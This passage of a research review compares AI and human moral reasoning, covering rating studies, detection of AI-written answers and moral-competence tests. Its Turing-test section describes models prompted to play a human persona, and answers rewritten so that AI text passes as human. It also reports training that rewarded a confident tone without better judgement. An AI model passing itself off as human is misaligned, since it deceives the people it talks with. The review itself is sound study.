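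The closest blind test of GPT-5 is about self-discipline. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum for people trying to become more disciplined. They recruited 161 raters whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and personal trainers. For each request, the raters saw four unlabelled replies: one from GPT-4o, one from GPT-5 and two that forum users had upvoted, including the top-rated one.

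The raters ranked both models above both human replies, and the gap grew when they considered which advice would do the most good over several months. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o and scored slightly lower on most individual qualities, so a model that does better on benchmarks won't necessarily give advice that people like more. At the end, the raters marked the replies they thought an AI had written, and they marked the models' replies far more often than the human ones. Some may have already suspected which replies were the AI's while ranking, but the raters as a group still preferred them.

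Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, asked people and newer models to suggest two alternatives to the courses of action offered in moral dilemmas. One had to be a compromise that kept something important from each side. The other had to reframe the problem, for example by considering someone whom the original options ignored. The human writers were graduate students or people with graduate degrees, and the models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. Each suggestion had to fit into about 25 words, so no writer could gain an advantage by writing more.

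Evaluators compared the suggestions in pairs, so a source no better or worse than the others would have won half of its comparisons. Human compromises won 29.3% of theirs and GPT-5's won 58.0%. For reframings, the figures were 23.7% and 67.7%. These gaps are much wider than those in the earlier experiments, perhaps partly because evaluators scored how well a suggestion balanced or reframed the conflict, which rewards writers who follow the definitions closely. When evaluators judged whether a reframing was feasible, the human suggestions won 43.0% of their comparisons, about the same as GPT-5's 43.8% and more than Qwen's 33.8%.

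Human-written proposals compared even better with GPT-5's when people chose what to do. In another part of the study, five people considered each dilemma and chose among the two original options and two added ones. The group chose an added option in 60.4% of dilemmas where people had written the additions, and in 62.2% where GPT-5 had written them. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of dilemmas were different, but it suggests that readers can rate an AI's proposal as better balanced or more imaginative without being more inclined to act on it.

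Researchers can't simply replace human raters with LLMs, which may show a strong preference for AI moral writing that people don't share. When Choi and colleagues gave the dilemmas to 15 LLMs, the models chose the added options 41.0% of the time when people had written them and 82.0% when GPT-5 had. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it used an automated judge to check how many of the considerations in philosophers' marking schemes the models had identified. Its results therefore concern what the models know about a case and don't show whether readers would prefer their answers.

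### Other countries and real conversations

No published study appears to have repeated the blind comparison of moral reasoning with raters chosen to represent a country outside the United States. Aharoni and colleagues warn that GPT-4's training data may over-represent Western views, and their raters and student writers were also Western. According to Scientific American, Dillion and her co-authors cite earlier evidence that LLMs are less aligned with the morality of non-Western populations. Where most people think adults should obey their parents, raters might prefer a local student's answer to a GPT model's appeal to personal autonomy. Translation would complicate such a test, because a model may write less well in some languages than in English, and raters might mark it down for its prose.

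There also seems to be no blind comparative test in which raters talk with each adviser. All the experiments above used finished passages. In a conversation, an adviser can ask what the letter left out, such as whether the friend's husband already knows about the affair, and adjust the advice. A newspaper columnist rarely gets that chance, so the format might help a human adviser more than it helps the AI. Conversations would also show how each adviser responds to pushback. A chatbot may give sound advice in its first reply but abandon it by the fourth if the user keeps insisting that they did nothing wrong, and raters who see only the first reply would miss this.

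## Can people tell AI moral reasoning from human moral reasoning?

People can usually tell AI moral reasoning from human moral reasoning more often than chance, but they make many mistakes. Raters picked out GPT-4's answers when shown them beside students' answers, and GPT-4o's when shown them beside Appiah's. Garcia and colleagues looked most closely at how people tell the two apart and whether doing so affects what they agree with. They published their results in August 2026, but their AI answers came from text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI released in 2022.

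### Sixty cases and a bonus for guessing right

The 60 cases came from a set that the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues used in 2004, and are of three kinds. Non-moral cases include whether to wait for a promotion before buying a new computer. In impersonal dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, the harm is indirect. In personal dilemmas, someone must cause the harm directly, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. In both trolley cases, one person dies to save five, but people are much less willing to push the man than to divert the trolley.

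The 30 human participants had answered each case once, so the researchers ran each model 30 times per case. They then recruited 230 raters, nine in ten in the UK and the rest in the US. Each rater read about 45 answers, one at a time, roughly half of them by an AI, and earned five cents for each correct guess about whether a human or an AI wrote the answer. The AI answers came from davinci-002 for one group of raters and davinci-003 for another. A third group read davinci-002's answers after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them to look human.

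Raters guessed correctly 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% with davinci-003, so the more advanced model was, if anything, easier to spot. These raters judged single answers, and an unbiased rater who gets 71% of those right should get about 78% of pairs right. That is slightly more than the seven in ten that the median rater got right with GPT-4 and the students. Aharoni and colleagues had made the GPT-4 and student answers more alike in style, so the lower score doesn't mean that GPT-4 wrote more like a person.

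With davinci-003, raters were more accurate on both kinds of moral dilemma than on the non-moral cases, but with davinci-002, accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of case.

The rewriting reduced accuracy for all three kinds of case. In personal dilemmas, accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance. GPT-3.5 was given only short instructions and a few human answers to imitate, and it added so many spelling mistakes that the researchers had to correct about a fifth of them.

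### What raters went by

Raters tended to guess "human" when an answer was short, contained typos or used the first person. These clues made sense because the people in the study wrote shorter answers than the models, made more typos and said "I" more often. The rewritten AI answers matched the human ones on length and typos. Raters then stopped relying on length but still treated typos as a sign of a human writer, although they no longer were. The first person remained a useful clue because the rewriting instructions didn't mention it.

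The researchers trained a classifier to predict from an answer's vocabulary whether an AI had written it, whether a rater would think so, and whether the rater would agree with it. They then measured how much each word contributed to the predictions. "Appropriate" was a strong sign of AI writing because the cases asked whether it was appropriate to do something, and the models often repeated the question in their answers. Asked about leaving a man by the roadside to protect a car's leather upholstery, davinci-003 restated the whole question before explaining that the mess was "a small price to pay for saving someone's life". Raters noticed this habit, and they also associated "additionally" and "reason" with AI.

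Hardly any of these stylistic clues affected whether raters agreed with an answer. Length and typos had no detectable effect on agreement, and writing in the first person had a detectable effect only in the rewritten answers.

The language of costs and benefits was linked both to raters' guesses about whether an answer came from an AI and to their agreement with it. In the rewritten answers, words such as "save" and "sacrificing" were more typical of the AI, and raters took them as a sign of AI. Raters were also less likely to agree with justifications containing "lives", "save" or "deaths", and more likely to agree with those containing "murder", which often appeared in statements that killing innocent people is always wrong.

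These raters seem to have expected a machine to calculate, yet neither model's verdicts were more utilitarian than the human participants', and davinci-003's were less so in personal dilemmas. But the evidence about individual words is weaker than the evidence about length or typos. The word "deaths" appears mostly in answers to the grimmest cases, where raters often disagreed with the utilitarian option, so the classifier may have partly learned which case an answer was about.

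### More agreement with AI answers, less with suspected ones

Garcia and colleagues found that raters agreed more with answers actually written by people in non-moral cases and more with those actually written by the AI in personal dilemmas, with no significant difference in impersonal ones. In all three kinds of case, raters agreed less with answers they thought the AI had written than with those they thought a person had written.

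These seemingly contradictory results for personal dilemmas can both be true because raters often guess wrong. Suppose raters correctly identify 70 of 100 AI answers and 70 of 100 human answers. Suppose also that the AI answers are more appealing, which raises agreement by 20 percentage points, and that suspecting that an AI wrote an answer lowers agreement by 20 points.

| | Rater guesses "AI" | Rater guesses "human" | Overall agreement |
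|---|---|---|---|
| 100 AI answers | 35 of 70 (50%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 56% |
| 100 human answers | 9 of 30 (30%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 44% |
| Overall agreement | 44% | 56% | |

Raters agree with 56% of the AI's answers and 44% of the human ones (rows), but with 44% of the answers they attribute to an AI and 56% of those they attribute to a person (columns). If they identified every source correctly, the rows and columns would compare the same answers, and these two findings couldn't both hold. Raters agree most often with the 30 AI answers they mistake for human ones.

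When Garcia and colleagues pooled the original answers from both models, raters judging personal dilemmas agreed significantly more with the AI's answers and significantly less with answers they thought an AI had written. Analysed separately, each model's answers produced only one significant effect. With davinci-003, it was the preference for the AI's answers, and with davinci-002, it was the lower agreement with answers raters thought an AI had written. Each group had fewer than 80 raters, so either missing effect may have been too small to detect. The researchers also hadn't registered their analyses in advance. It is therefore fairly safe to say that both effects exist somewhere in the data, but less safe to say that the same readers prefer an AI's moral answers while marking down the ones they suspect an AI wrote.

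The preference for davinci-003 may also reflect its verdicts more than its reasoning. It rejected harmful acts in personal dilemmas more consistently than the human participants did, and many raters probably rejected those acts too. The verdict counted for half of the agreement score, so a model could score well by giving the popular answer more reliably than 30 different people did.

Garcia and colleagues attribute the effect of belief to a bias towards one's own group, in which people favour whatever they think a fellow human wrote. They expect the effect to hold for newer models, since it depends more on readers' attitudes than on the quality of the AI. But some raters may have disliked an answer first and then assumed a machine wrote it. Cost-benefit wording, such as talk of saving lives, may also have made an answer seem both less acceptable and more machine-like, without either impression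 causing the other.

### Whether good reasoning gives the AI away

Aharoni and colleagues suspected that raters recognised GPT-4 because its answers were better than the human ones. If so, GPT-4 failed the original test because its better answers distinguished it from people, just as a machine that returns every lost wallet would fail because people don't always do so.

The study's own results give only limited support to the idea that quality gave GPT-4 away. If it had, raters should have identified GPT-4 more easily in the moral cases, where they preferred it more strongly. Instead, they were slightly less accurate there, at about 70% compared with 73% for the conventional cases, though ten cases are too few to settle the matter.

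In the GPT-3.5 experiment, raters tended to attribute the answers they agreed with to humans, or showed no clear pattern. This also doesn't fit well with the idea that people treat good moral reasoning as the mark of a machine, since they would then have attributed those answers to the AI.

When Aharoni and colleagues asked raters how the human and AI answers differed, 70% pointed to word choice, 70% to length, 58% to emotionality and 48% to rationality. Raters answered after learning that an AI was involved, so some may have made up reasons for a hunch. Still, their answers are consistent with the evidence from GPT-3.5 that people notice how a passage is written at least as much as what it recommends.

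If polish is the main clue, an AI should be harder to spot beside a professional writer, but the results are mixed. Meincke and colleagues note that earlier research found readers couldn't tell ChatGPT's ethical advice from that of professional sources, including The Ethicist. Yet raters could tell GPT-4o's advice from Appiah's, even though he makes few typos. Meincke and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been recognisable beside the students because nobody had told it to imitate a human expert.

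A correct guess shows that a reader noticed some difference between the two texts, but that difference may have nothing to do with morality. For example, a reader might identify an AI by its perfect spelling, which isn't evidence of whether it can weigh a promise against a friend's safety. This is a problem for the original MTT, which counts identification as a failure regardless of how the reader identified the machine. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the only clue that might reflect a different way of thinking about right and wrong was talk of costs and benefits, yet the models' verdicts were no more utilitarian than people's.

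### Models told to play a person

In general Turing tests, where judges can talk about anything, whether a model passes can depend on the instructions it is given. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge exchange messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then say which was the person. The judges were undergraduates in San Diego and people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

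Some of the models were told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it played this character. Undergraduate judges, who were comparing it with fellow students, still chose it in 69% of games. When GPT-4.5 had no character to play but was still told to convince judges that it was human, they chose it in only 36% of games. Judges chose GPT-4o without the character in 21% of games, about as often as ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s (23%).

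Five minutes isn't long, so the researchers ran another experiment with 15-minute conversations. They used GPT-5, with the same character, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games.

An AI passed a Turing test in which judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have chosen it about half the time, so they were responding to real differences and drawing the wrong conclusion from them. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a participant's behaviour fits the judge's idea of a human, or clashes with the judge's idea of an AI. Some judges, for example, took ELIZA for a person because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Judges most often gave linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.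 Judges were unusually accurate when they chose a participant as the human for not knowing something.

Models have also become much better at passing as human. Jones and Bergen found in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) that GPT-3.5 passed in 20% of games in a public online test, slightly behind ELIZA's 22%. The best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7%, and real people in only 66%. The judges spoke to one partner at a time, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those from later tests. But they suggest that the models used in the most detailed study of moral text were poor at passing as human, even by the standards of the following year.

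Other conversational studies have also mostly found that people are bad at telling AI from humans. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or with one of several LLMs playing characters. Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games but only 60% of those against a bot. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people worked in groups of three by text and then said which teammates were AI. They identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI, and 28% of the human ones. Their *d*′ was 0.117, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.257, so any ability to tell the difference was slight.

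*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model passed a Turing test in Finnish, in games that had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. This suggests that a model can pass in long conversations and in a language other than English. However, only 36 people completed the experiment, so the evidence is weak.

None of these tests was about morality, and it is harder to guess how playing a character would affect a moral answer. It would probably make the AI harder to spot, as the rewriting did with davinci-002, but it might also make the answer worse. A model playing an introverted teenager could write two lines of slang about a dying parent that pass as human but are poor advice, so instructions that help a model pass the original MTT could make it fail the comparative one. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, raters had no significant preference for either source once the AI's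 answers had been rewritten. This is only weak evidence that rewriting made the answers worse, because the raters' preference for davinci-002 in personal dilemmas hadn't been significant before the rewriting either.

### Clues that go out of date

When readers can't identify an AI, its writing may be indistinguishable from a person's, or the readers may have missed the differences. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed a study to separate these explanations. People and GPT models read short stories about social situations such as deception, irony and misunderstanding, and answered a question about what a character thought or meant. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could spot the AI by its mistakes. Then 3,824 people each read one human answer and one AI answer. Some had to pick out the AI's answer, and the others the human's.

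People could tell the moral reasoning of both GPT-4 and GPT-5 from a human's at better than chance, but GPT-5 was harder to spot. When they looked for the AI's answer, their scores correspond to roughly three-quarters correct for GPT-4 and two-thirds for GPT-5. When they looked for the human answer, they got a little over 70% right with GPT-4 and about 55% with GPT-5.

Human and AI answers still differed, though. A simple statistical model using 12 text features, including length, punctuation and typos, identified the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also much better than people at telling its own answers from human ones. So the text contained clues that readers missed. GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, and many readers still judged by length with GPT-5, even though its answers weren't longer. Punctuation and the absence of typos would have been better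 clues. Frequent chatbot users made better use of them when looking for the AI's answer, perhaps because they had seen more recent AI writing.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar change between models in replies to requests for advice on self-discipline. The advisers they recruited judged GPT-5's replies to be AI-written less often than GPT-4o's. They also mistook about one in five human comments for AI writing.

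Given these results, people would probably now identify AI moral answers less accurately than the 71% recorded with davinci-003. But no published experiment appears to have asked people to identify moral answers by GPT-5 or any newer model, or by a model told to write as a particular person. Researchers who run such an experiment could also train a classifier on the same answers. If both people and the classifier did no better than chance, the AI's moral writing would be close to a human's in every feature the classifier could measure. If only the people failed, they were probably looking for the wrong things.

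## Do the high ratings come from the reasoning or from the writing?

Some of GPT-4's lead over the students probably came from its prose. The ratings alone can't show how much, because GPT-4's answers differed from the students' in reasoning and style, and every rater saw both at once.

In November 2025, Warren, Nichols, Petersen, Shalin and Almor published a response to the experiment in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that Warren and colleagues found that specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features can lead people to see an AI as morally superior. Psycholinguistic features are measurable properties of wording that affect how people process a text.

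Two of the original authors, Aharoni and Nahmias, published a reply. Liew and colleagues cite both the reply and the original study for the view that sophisticated language and structure may shape how intelligent an LLM seems. If that summary is fair, both sides agree that style matters but disagree about how much of the result it explains.

Aharoni and colleagues wrote in the original paper that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, because readers use a writer's choice of words to work out what the writer means. GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. The researchers varied the line spacing to make this less obvious, but they didn't shorten GPT-4's answers further because they wanted to keep its natural way of writing.

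### What ten pairs can show

Suppose a critic counts the long words in all 20 passages and finds more in GPT-4's answer every time. Long words would then predict the ratings, but so would any other consistent difference between GPT-4's answers and the students'. If GPT-4 also reasoned better in every pair, the word counts couldn't show which difference the raters were responding to.

Comparing the pairs with one another would be more informative, because it could show whether GPT-4 won by more when its vocabulary was further from the student's. But ten pairs are too few to test this well. A correlation across ten data points has to reach about 0.63 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, which is strong for psychology, a study with ten pairs would detect it only about 30% of the time, and it would take nearly 30 pairs to raise that to 80%. More raters wouldn't help, because they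 would only measure the same ten pairs more precisely.

A critic who tests 20 unrelated features at the usual 5% threshold also has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" predictor by luck. So even if a stylistic explanation fits the ratings, an analysis of these passages can't show that style caused them.

The ratings contain some evidence on both sides. Raters who favoured GPT-4 on one of the ten qualities tended to favour it on the others, so a good general impression may have raised all their ratings. Clever-sounding prose might create that impression, because people may link intelligence with morality. Liew and colleagues asked 758 people to imagine taking a moral problem to a chatbot, and those who thought such chatbots more intelligent also thought them more moral. But a general impression can't fully explain the ratings, because GPT-4 had no lead on compassion.

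### Which features belong to the reasoning

One way to sort the features is by whether changing them would change the moral claim. Length, vocabulary and polish carry no moral content by this test. For example, GPT-4 wrote that the robber violated the passer-by's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A student could have made much the same claim in less educated-sounding language by writing that people have a right to be safe and to run their own lives.

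The number of reasons, their relevance and the attention paid to the people affected are all part of the reasoning. For example, the student pointed out that the victim suffers whether or not the gun goes off. Deleting that sentence would remove a good reason that GPT-4 didn't give.

Other features are harder to classify as reasoning or writing. Words such as "because" and "unless" can show how one consideration bears on another, so clear structure is partly a matter of good reasoning. A qualification can be important ("unless he was stealing to feed his children") or empty ("some might argue otherwise"). Length also partly depends on the reasoning, since three reasons take more room than one.

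Statistical corrections for style are risky. If good reasoners write longer answers because they notice more, adjusting for length will remove some of the effect of their reasoning. But if analysts don't adjust for length, they will mistake any effect of padding for an effect of reasoning. Experimenters can avoid this choice by rewording a passage while keeping its reasons.

### Experiments that change the wording

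Garcia and colleagues came close to doing this when they had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to look human. With the rewritten answers, raters no longer leaned towards the AI in personal dilemmas, and the researchers concluded that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable people find a moral judgement.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The significant result comes from comparing three sets of answers, one of which came from davinci-003, a different model that gave different verdicts. On the other hand, the experiment could have missed a real effect of style on how people judged the justifications, because the rewriting did not change the verdicts and agreement with the verdict made up half the score.

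The same study also found that neither length nor typos had a detectable effect on agreement, which is evidence against a simple stylistic explanation. But GPT-4 did best against the students on measures other than agreement. A reader can agree equally with a blunt answer and an elegant one and still think the elegant writer is more intelligent.

If raters saw only "wrong" or "not wrong" beside each case, the writing couldn't affect their ratings. This would show how much of an AI's advantage comes from giving popular verdicts, but it wouldn't help with the robbery, where both writers gave the same verdict. Aharoni and colleagues suggest having the writers express their moral responses in illustrations instead of words, though the style of a drawing could also affect the ratings.

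Mathematics is a useful comparison because correct reasoning is easier to identify there. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) looked at why LLMs often misgrade the work of real students. To test whether untidy presentation confused the LLMs, the researchers rewrote 72 badly misgraded answers in a standard format, preserving the logic. The grades were still badly wrong for 88.9% of them, so the main difficulty seems to have been the students' reasoning. Polishing the philosophy students' answers might likewise leave much of GPT-4's lead in place, although we can't infer that from mathematics alone.

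### What readers and AI graders reward

People often prefer longer answers when they rate chatbots on ordinary questions. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people asked their own questions and voted between two answers, the longer one won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Lists and bold text also helped. Voters may have liked length for its own sake, but longer answers also tended to be more complete.

LLMs that grade text have a similar preference for length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLMs compared summaries of news and other articles, and they chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs in which they reached a decision. The chosen summary was only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

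*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness with two comparisons. In one, an AI grader chooses between an answer and the same answer padded with filler. In the other, it chooses between a complete answer and a shortened one that leaves something out. A grader that responds only to length will pick the longer text both times, while one that responds only to quality will pick the complete answer but won't favour the padded one. Three models, including a Llama model, chose the padded answers more often, while a Claude model chose the unpadded ones slightly more often. All four nearly always chose the complete answer, so the three that favoured padding were also responding to quality.

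Presentation can also affect ratings of qualities unrelated to it. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) varied the style of research proposals and found that AI graders were better at detecting differences in style than in substance. Style had its largest effect on ratings of clarity, which is reasonable, but its next largest was on feasibility, even though describing a project well doesn't make it easier to carry out. Style could affect ratings of a moral writer's trustworthiness in the same way.

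The most direct evidence about moral arguments comes from De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, write arguments about dilemmas from classic novels and then judge which of its own arguments were better. They trained the model to write more like the winners. To check the model's judgements, they gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. When it made the same choice whichever argument came first, it agreed with people 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where people's preference was strongest.

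Training made the model use "must" and "should" far more often and "because" less often, and its judge rewarded those words of obligation more than any other feature that changed. The model didn't use more moral vocabulary in general. For example, it used fewer Kantian terms, even when asked to argue as a Kantian. It also became more decisive. When the options came in the opposite order, it changed its answer in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3% before training.

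The trained model's moral judgement didn't improve. It picked the right moral for a fable 53.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% before training. When it was given each side's account of a personal conflict in turn, it was still about as likely to agree with whoever was telling the story. So a judge can agree with people about what makes a good argument, yet training a model on its ratings can reward a confident tone without improving the model's moral judgement. The experiment doesn't show that human readers would reward "must" in an answer about a robbery. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on people's ratings of its answers, so GPT-4 may also have learned a style that raters like.

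Readers can misjudge the reasoning in both human and AI writing. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), about 54% of readers preferred a human-written piece to an AI-written one, and about 25% preferred the AI's. Readers who preferred the human piece mistook off-topic passages for smooth, coherent argument, while those who thought the AI's piece was equal or better missed its made-up evidence.

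### The same reasons in different prose

An experiment with four versions of each answer would separate the two explanations. Each version would combine good or poor reasons with plain or polished prose. Here are four invented answers about the robbery. Each gives the same verdict and two reasons in about 20 words.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasons** | It's wrong. He could kill the man, and being held at gunpoint is terrifying even if nobody gets shot. | This act is wrong. It places the passer-by's life in jeopardy and inflicts profound terror, irrespective of whether the weapon is discharged. |
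| **Poor reasons** | It's wrong. He could get caught, and the man might not have much money on him anyway. | This act is wrong. It exposes the perpetrator to a considerable risk of apprehension, and the passer-by may be carrying insufficient funds. |

The poor reasons are about the robber's convenience and ignore the victim. Kantians and utilitarians would both reject them as an account of what is wrong with the robbery, so the experimenters wouldn't have to choose between ethical theories. For less obvious cases, they could give ethicists a bare list of the reasons and ask which are good.

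Each explanation predicts a different pattern. The numbers below are invented average ratings of moral judgement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What raters respond to | Good, polished | Good, plain | Poor, polished | Poor, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the writing | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Only the reasoning | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Both, equally | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The reasoning, unless polish hides its faults | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

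The first two rows differ only in the middle columns, which pair good reasons with plain prose and poor reasons with polished prose. Comparing GPT-4 with students can't provide these combinations if the better reasons usually come with the better prose. The last row would be the most worrying result for people who take advice from chatbots, because they would recognise a bad argument from a friend but miss the same argument in fluent prose.

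The rewriting has to leave the reasons intact. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes instructions that could be adapted for this. They tell a model to change only word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, and to keep every argument and conclusion. A second set tells it to make a text about 50% longer by restating points, which could be used to test the effect of length separately. Readers who don't know the study's purpose could then list the reasons they find in each version, and the experimenters could discard any set of versions where the lists don't match.

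*ValueBlindBench* (2026) shows what can go wrong without such a check. A panel of LLMs graded explanations of investment decisions. The honest explanations used as a comparison averaged 4.35, those with wrong reasoning averaged 1.44, and very terse ones averaged 1.54. Because terse explanations scored almost as low as wrong ones, the low scores for wrong reasoning aren't enough to show that the panel was good at judging substance. The terse explanations may have lost marks for their style or for leaving out points that counted towards the grade, and the results can't fully separate these possibilities.

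Even a clean result would depend on how much the experimenters varied the reasoning and the style. Reasoning will appear to matter most if the poor reasons are absurd, and style will if the plain versions are barely literate. To explain GPT-4's lead, the experimenters should take the real answers and rewrite the student's reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the student's. Suppose the student's original answer is rated 4.0 on average and GPT-4's is rated 4.7. If the student's reasons get 4.5 in GPT-4's style, and GPT-4's reasons get 4.2 in the student's, style accounts for 0.5 of the 0.7-point gap and reasoning for 0.2.

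Each rater should see only one version of each case, since someone who read two might guess the purpose of the experiment. The experiment would also need many more than ten cases, because with so few, a handful of unusually good or bad rewrites could decide the result.

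## How good is AI moral judgement on tests that do not rely on readers' impressions?

The LLMs of 2026 are good at identifying what matters morally in a written case, but less good at giving consistent verdicts. Rewording a question has reversed some models' verdicts, and in mid-2026 even the best models still had conflicting preferences fairly often.

These results concern **moral competence**, the skill of noticing what matters morally in a case, weighing it and reaching a defensible judgement. Readers can like an answer for reasons other than the moral competence it shows, so researchers have looked for more direct ways to measure this skill. Some methods ask human judges narrower questions, and others use no human judges.

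### Scoring a judgement in parts

*Discerning What Matters* split moral judgement into five tasks. For each case, people and six LLMs listed up to five morally relevant features and divided 100 points among them by importance. They then explained why each feature mattered, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know.

Members of the public compared the answers in pairs and said which was better at each task. The scores are therefore still readers' opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that style may have influenced them. But asking which answer weighs the features better leaves less room for general liking to affect the scores than asking which writer is the better person.

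The researchers used these choices to calculate a strength score, β, for each source, with the score for the public's answers fixed at zero. A source with a score of β should beat a public answer with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β). GPT-4o's top score of 0.33 means it would win about 58% of the time. Like Aharoni and colleagues, the researchers kept only the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer.

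The first experiment used 12 standard cases from earlier research, and 590 people judged the answers. In one case, a technology reviewer finds a company's product potentially harmful and must choose between criticising it publicly and staying silent to protect the relationship. The case includes all the relevant facts.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one of them, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The day is warm, dogs are barking and a train goes by. The three children are thin, have holes in their clothes and try to hug him. His boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. The word "neglect" never appears, so a good adviser has to pick out the signs of it from the irrelevant details.

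This time there were 586 judges, and professional philosophers also answered the cases. The table shows how often each source would beat the public's answer. "Level" means the difference wasn't significant.

| Source | Finding features, standard cases | Finding features, cluttered cases | Weighing features, standard cases | Weighing features, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Level | 57% | Level |
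| o1 | 56% | Level | 56% | Level |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% | Level | Level |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Level | 45% | Level | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | Level | Level | Level | Level |
| Philosophers | Not tested | Level | Not tested | Level |

Four models were better than the public at finding the relevant features in the standard cases, but none were in the cluttered cases, where three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell the most, from 0.14 to −0.35.

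Results on the other tasks changed less. In the standard cases, only GPT-4o beat the public at giving reasons (0.18), and only Llama 3.3 beat it at reaching a clear conclusion (0.20). In the cluttered cases, no source differed significantly from the public on either task. Four models were better than the public at noticing missing information in the standard cases, with scores from 0.16 to 0.22, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash still was in the cluttered cases. The models' main weakness therefore seemed to be in noticing what mattered, more than in reasoning about it.

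Irrelevant detail may be only part of the explanation. The models could have seen the standard cases in training, but not the new ones. Different people also wrote the human answers, and this time most of the judges lived in the UK rather than North America. With only 12 cases in each experiment, a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks. The researchers take this to mean that their non-philosophers reasoned about as well as professionals. It could also mean that lay judges don't recognise expert reasoning, which was Gary Marcus's objection to the comparison between GPT-4o and Appiah. If so, the judges may also have missed real differences between the models.

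### Why ready-made cases flatter the models

Most research on AI moral judgement uses cases like the technology reviewer's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested LLMs' ethical competence. By their count, only one paper, which used an interactive test, gave models raw information and left them to work out what was morally relevant. They compare the usual approach to doing 99% of the work for the model and marking it on the last 1%.

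The person who writes a case helps to pick out the morally relevant details, partly by leaving other things out. In the robbery case given to GPT-4 and the students, the drugs, the alley and the gun all matter, and there are no irrelevant details about the weather or furniture. Words such as "steal" or "lie" also show where the moral problem is, and a closing question shows that somebody has to make a decision. Even without these clues, a reader will assume that each detail in a short story is there for a reason.

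Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may not provide any of this. They might describe a week of arguments with their sister and mention only in passing, or not at all, that she has stopped eating. A model that does well on ready-made cases could miss this most important fact.

Sixty-six of the 69 papers used fixed sets of cases, which may have appeared in newer models' training data. Only three tested whether a model could recognise when it needed more information. Nearly half the papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict.

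Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to test models on the information that an adviser or AI agent would really have, such as long recordings or logs of an agent's work, without cutting it down to the important moment. The model would first have to detect that the material raises a moral question. They also propose marking each step of a justification against experts' work, and testing whether users can steer a model towards a different ethical outlook without pushing it into unreasonable verdicts.

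Video tests include more irrelevant detail than written cases, but their results so far are hard to interpret. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, in which models that process images did far worse than people at judging what to do in first-person video. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both *Discerning What Matters* and the survey, found many of the test's multiple-choice questions ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer might have been reasonable (*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, 2026). Lazar's group has labelled 190 clips for a replacement, but it has no human scores to compare with the models'.

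### Distractions and newer models

If irrelevant details make models miss what matters, adding some to a case should change their answers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) preceded moral questions with short passages about things such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell.

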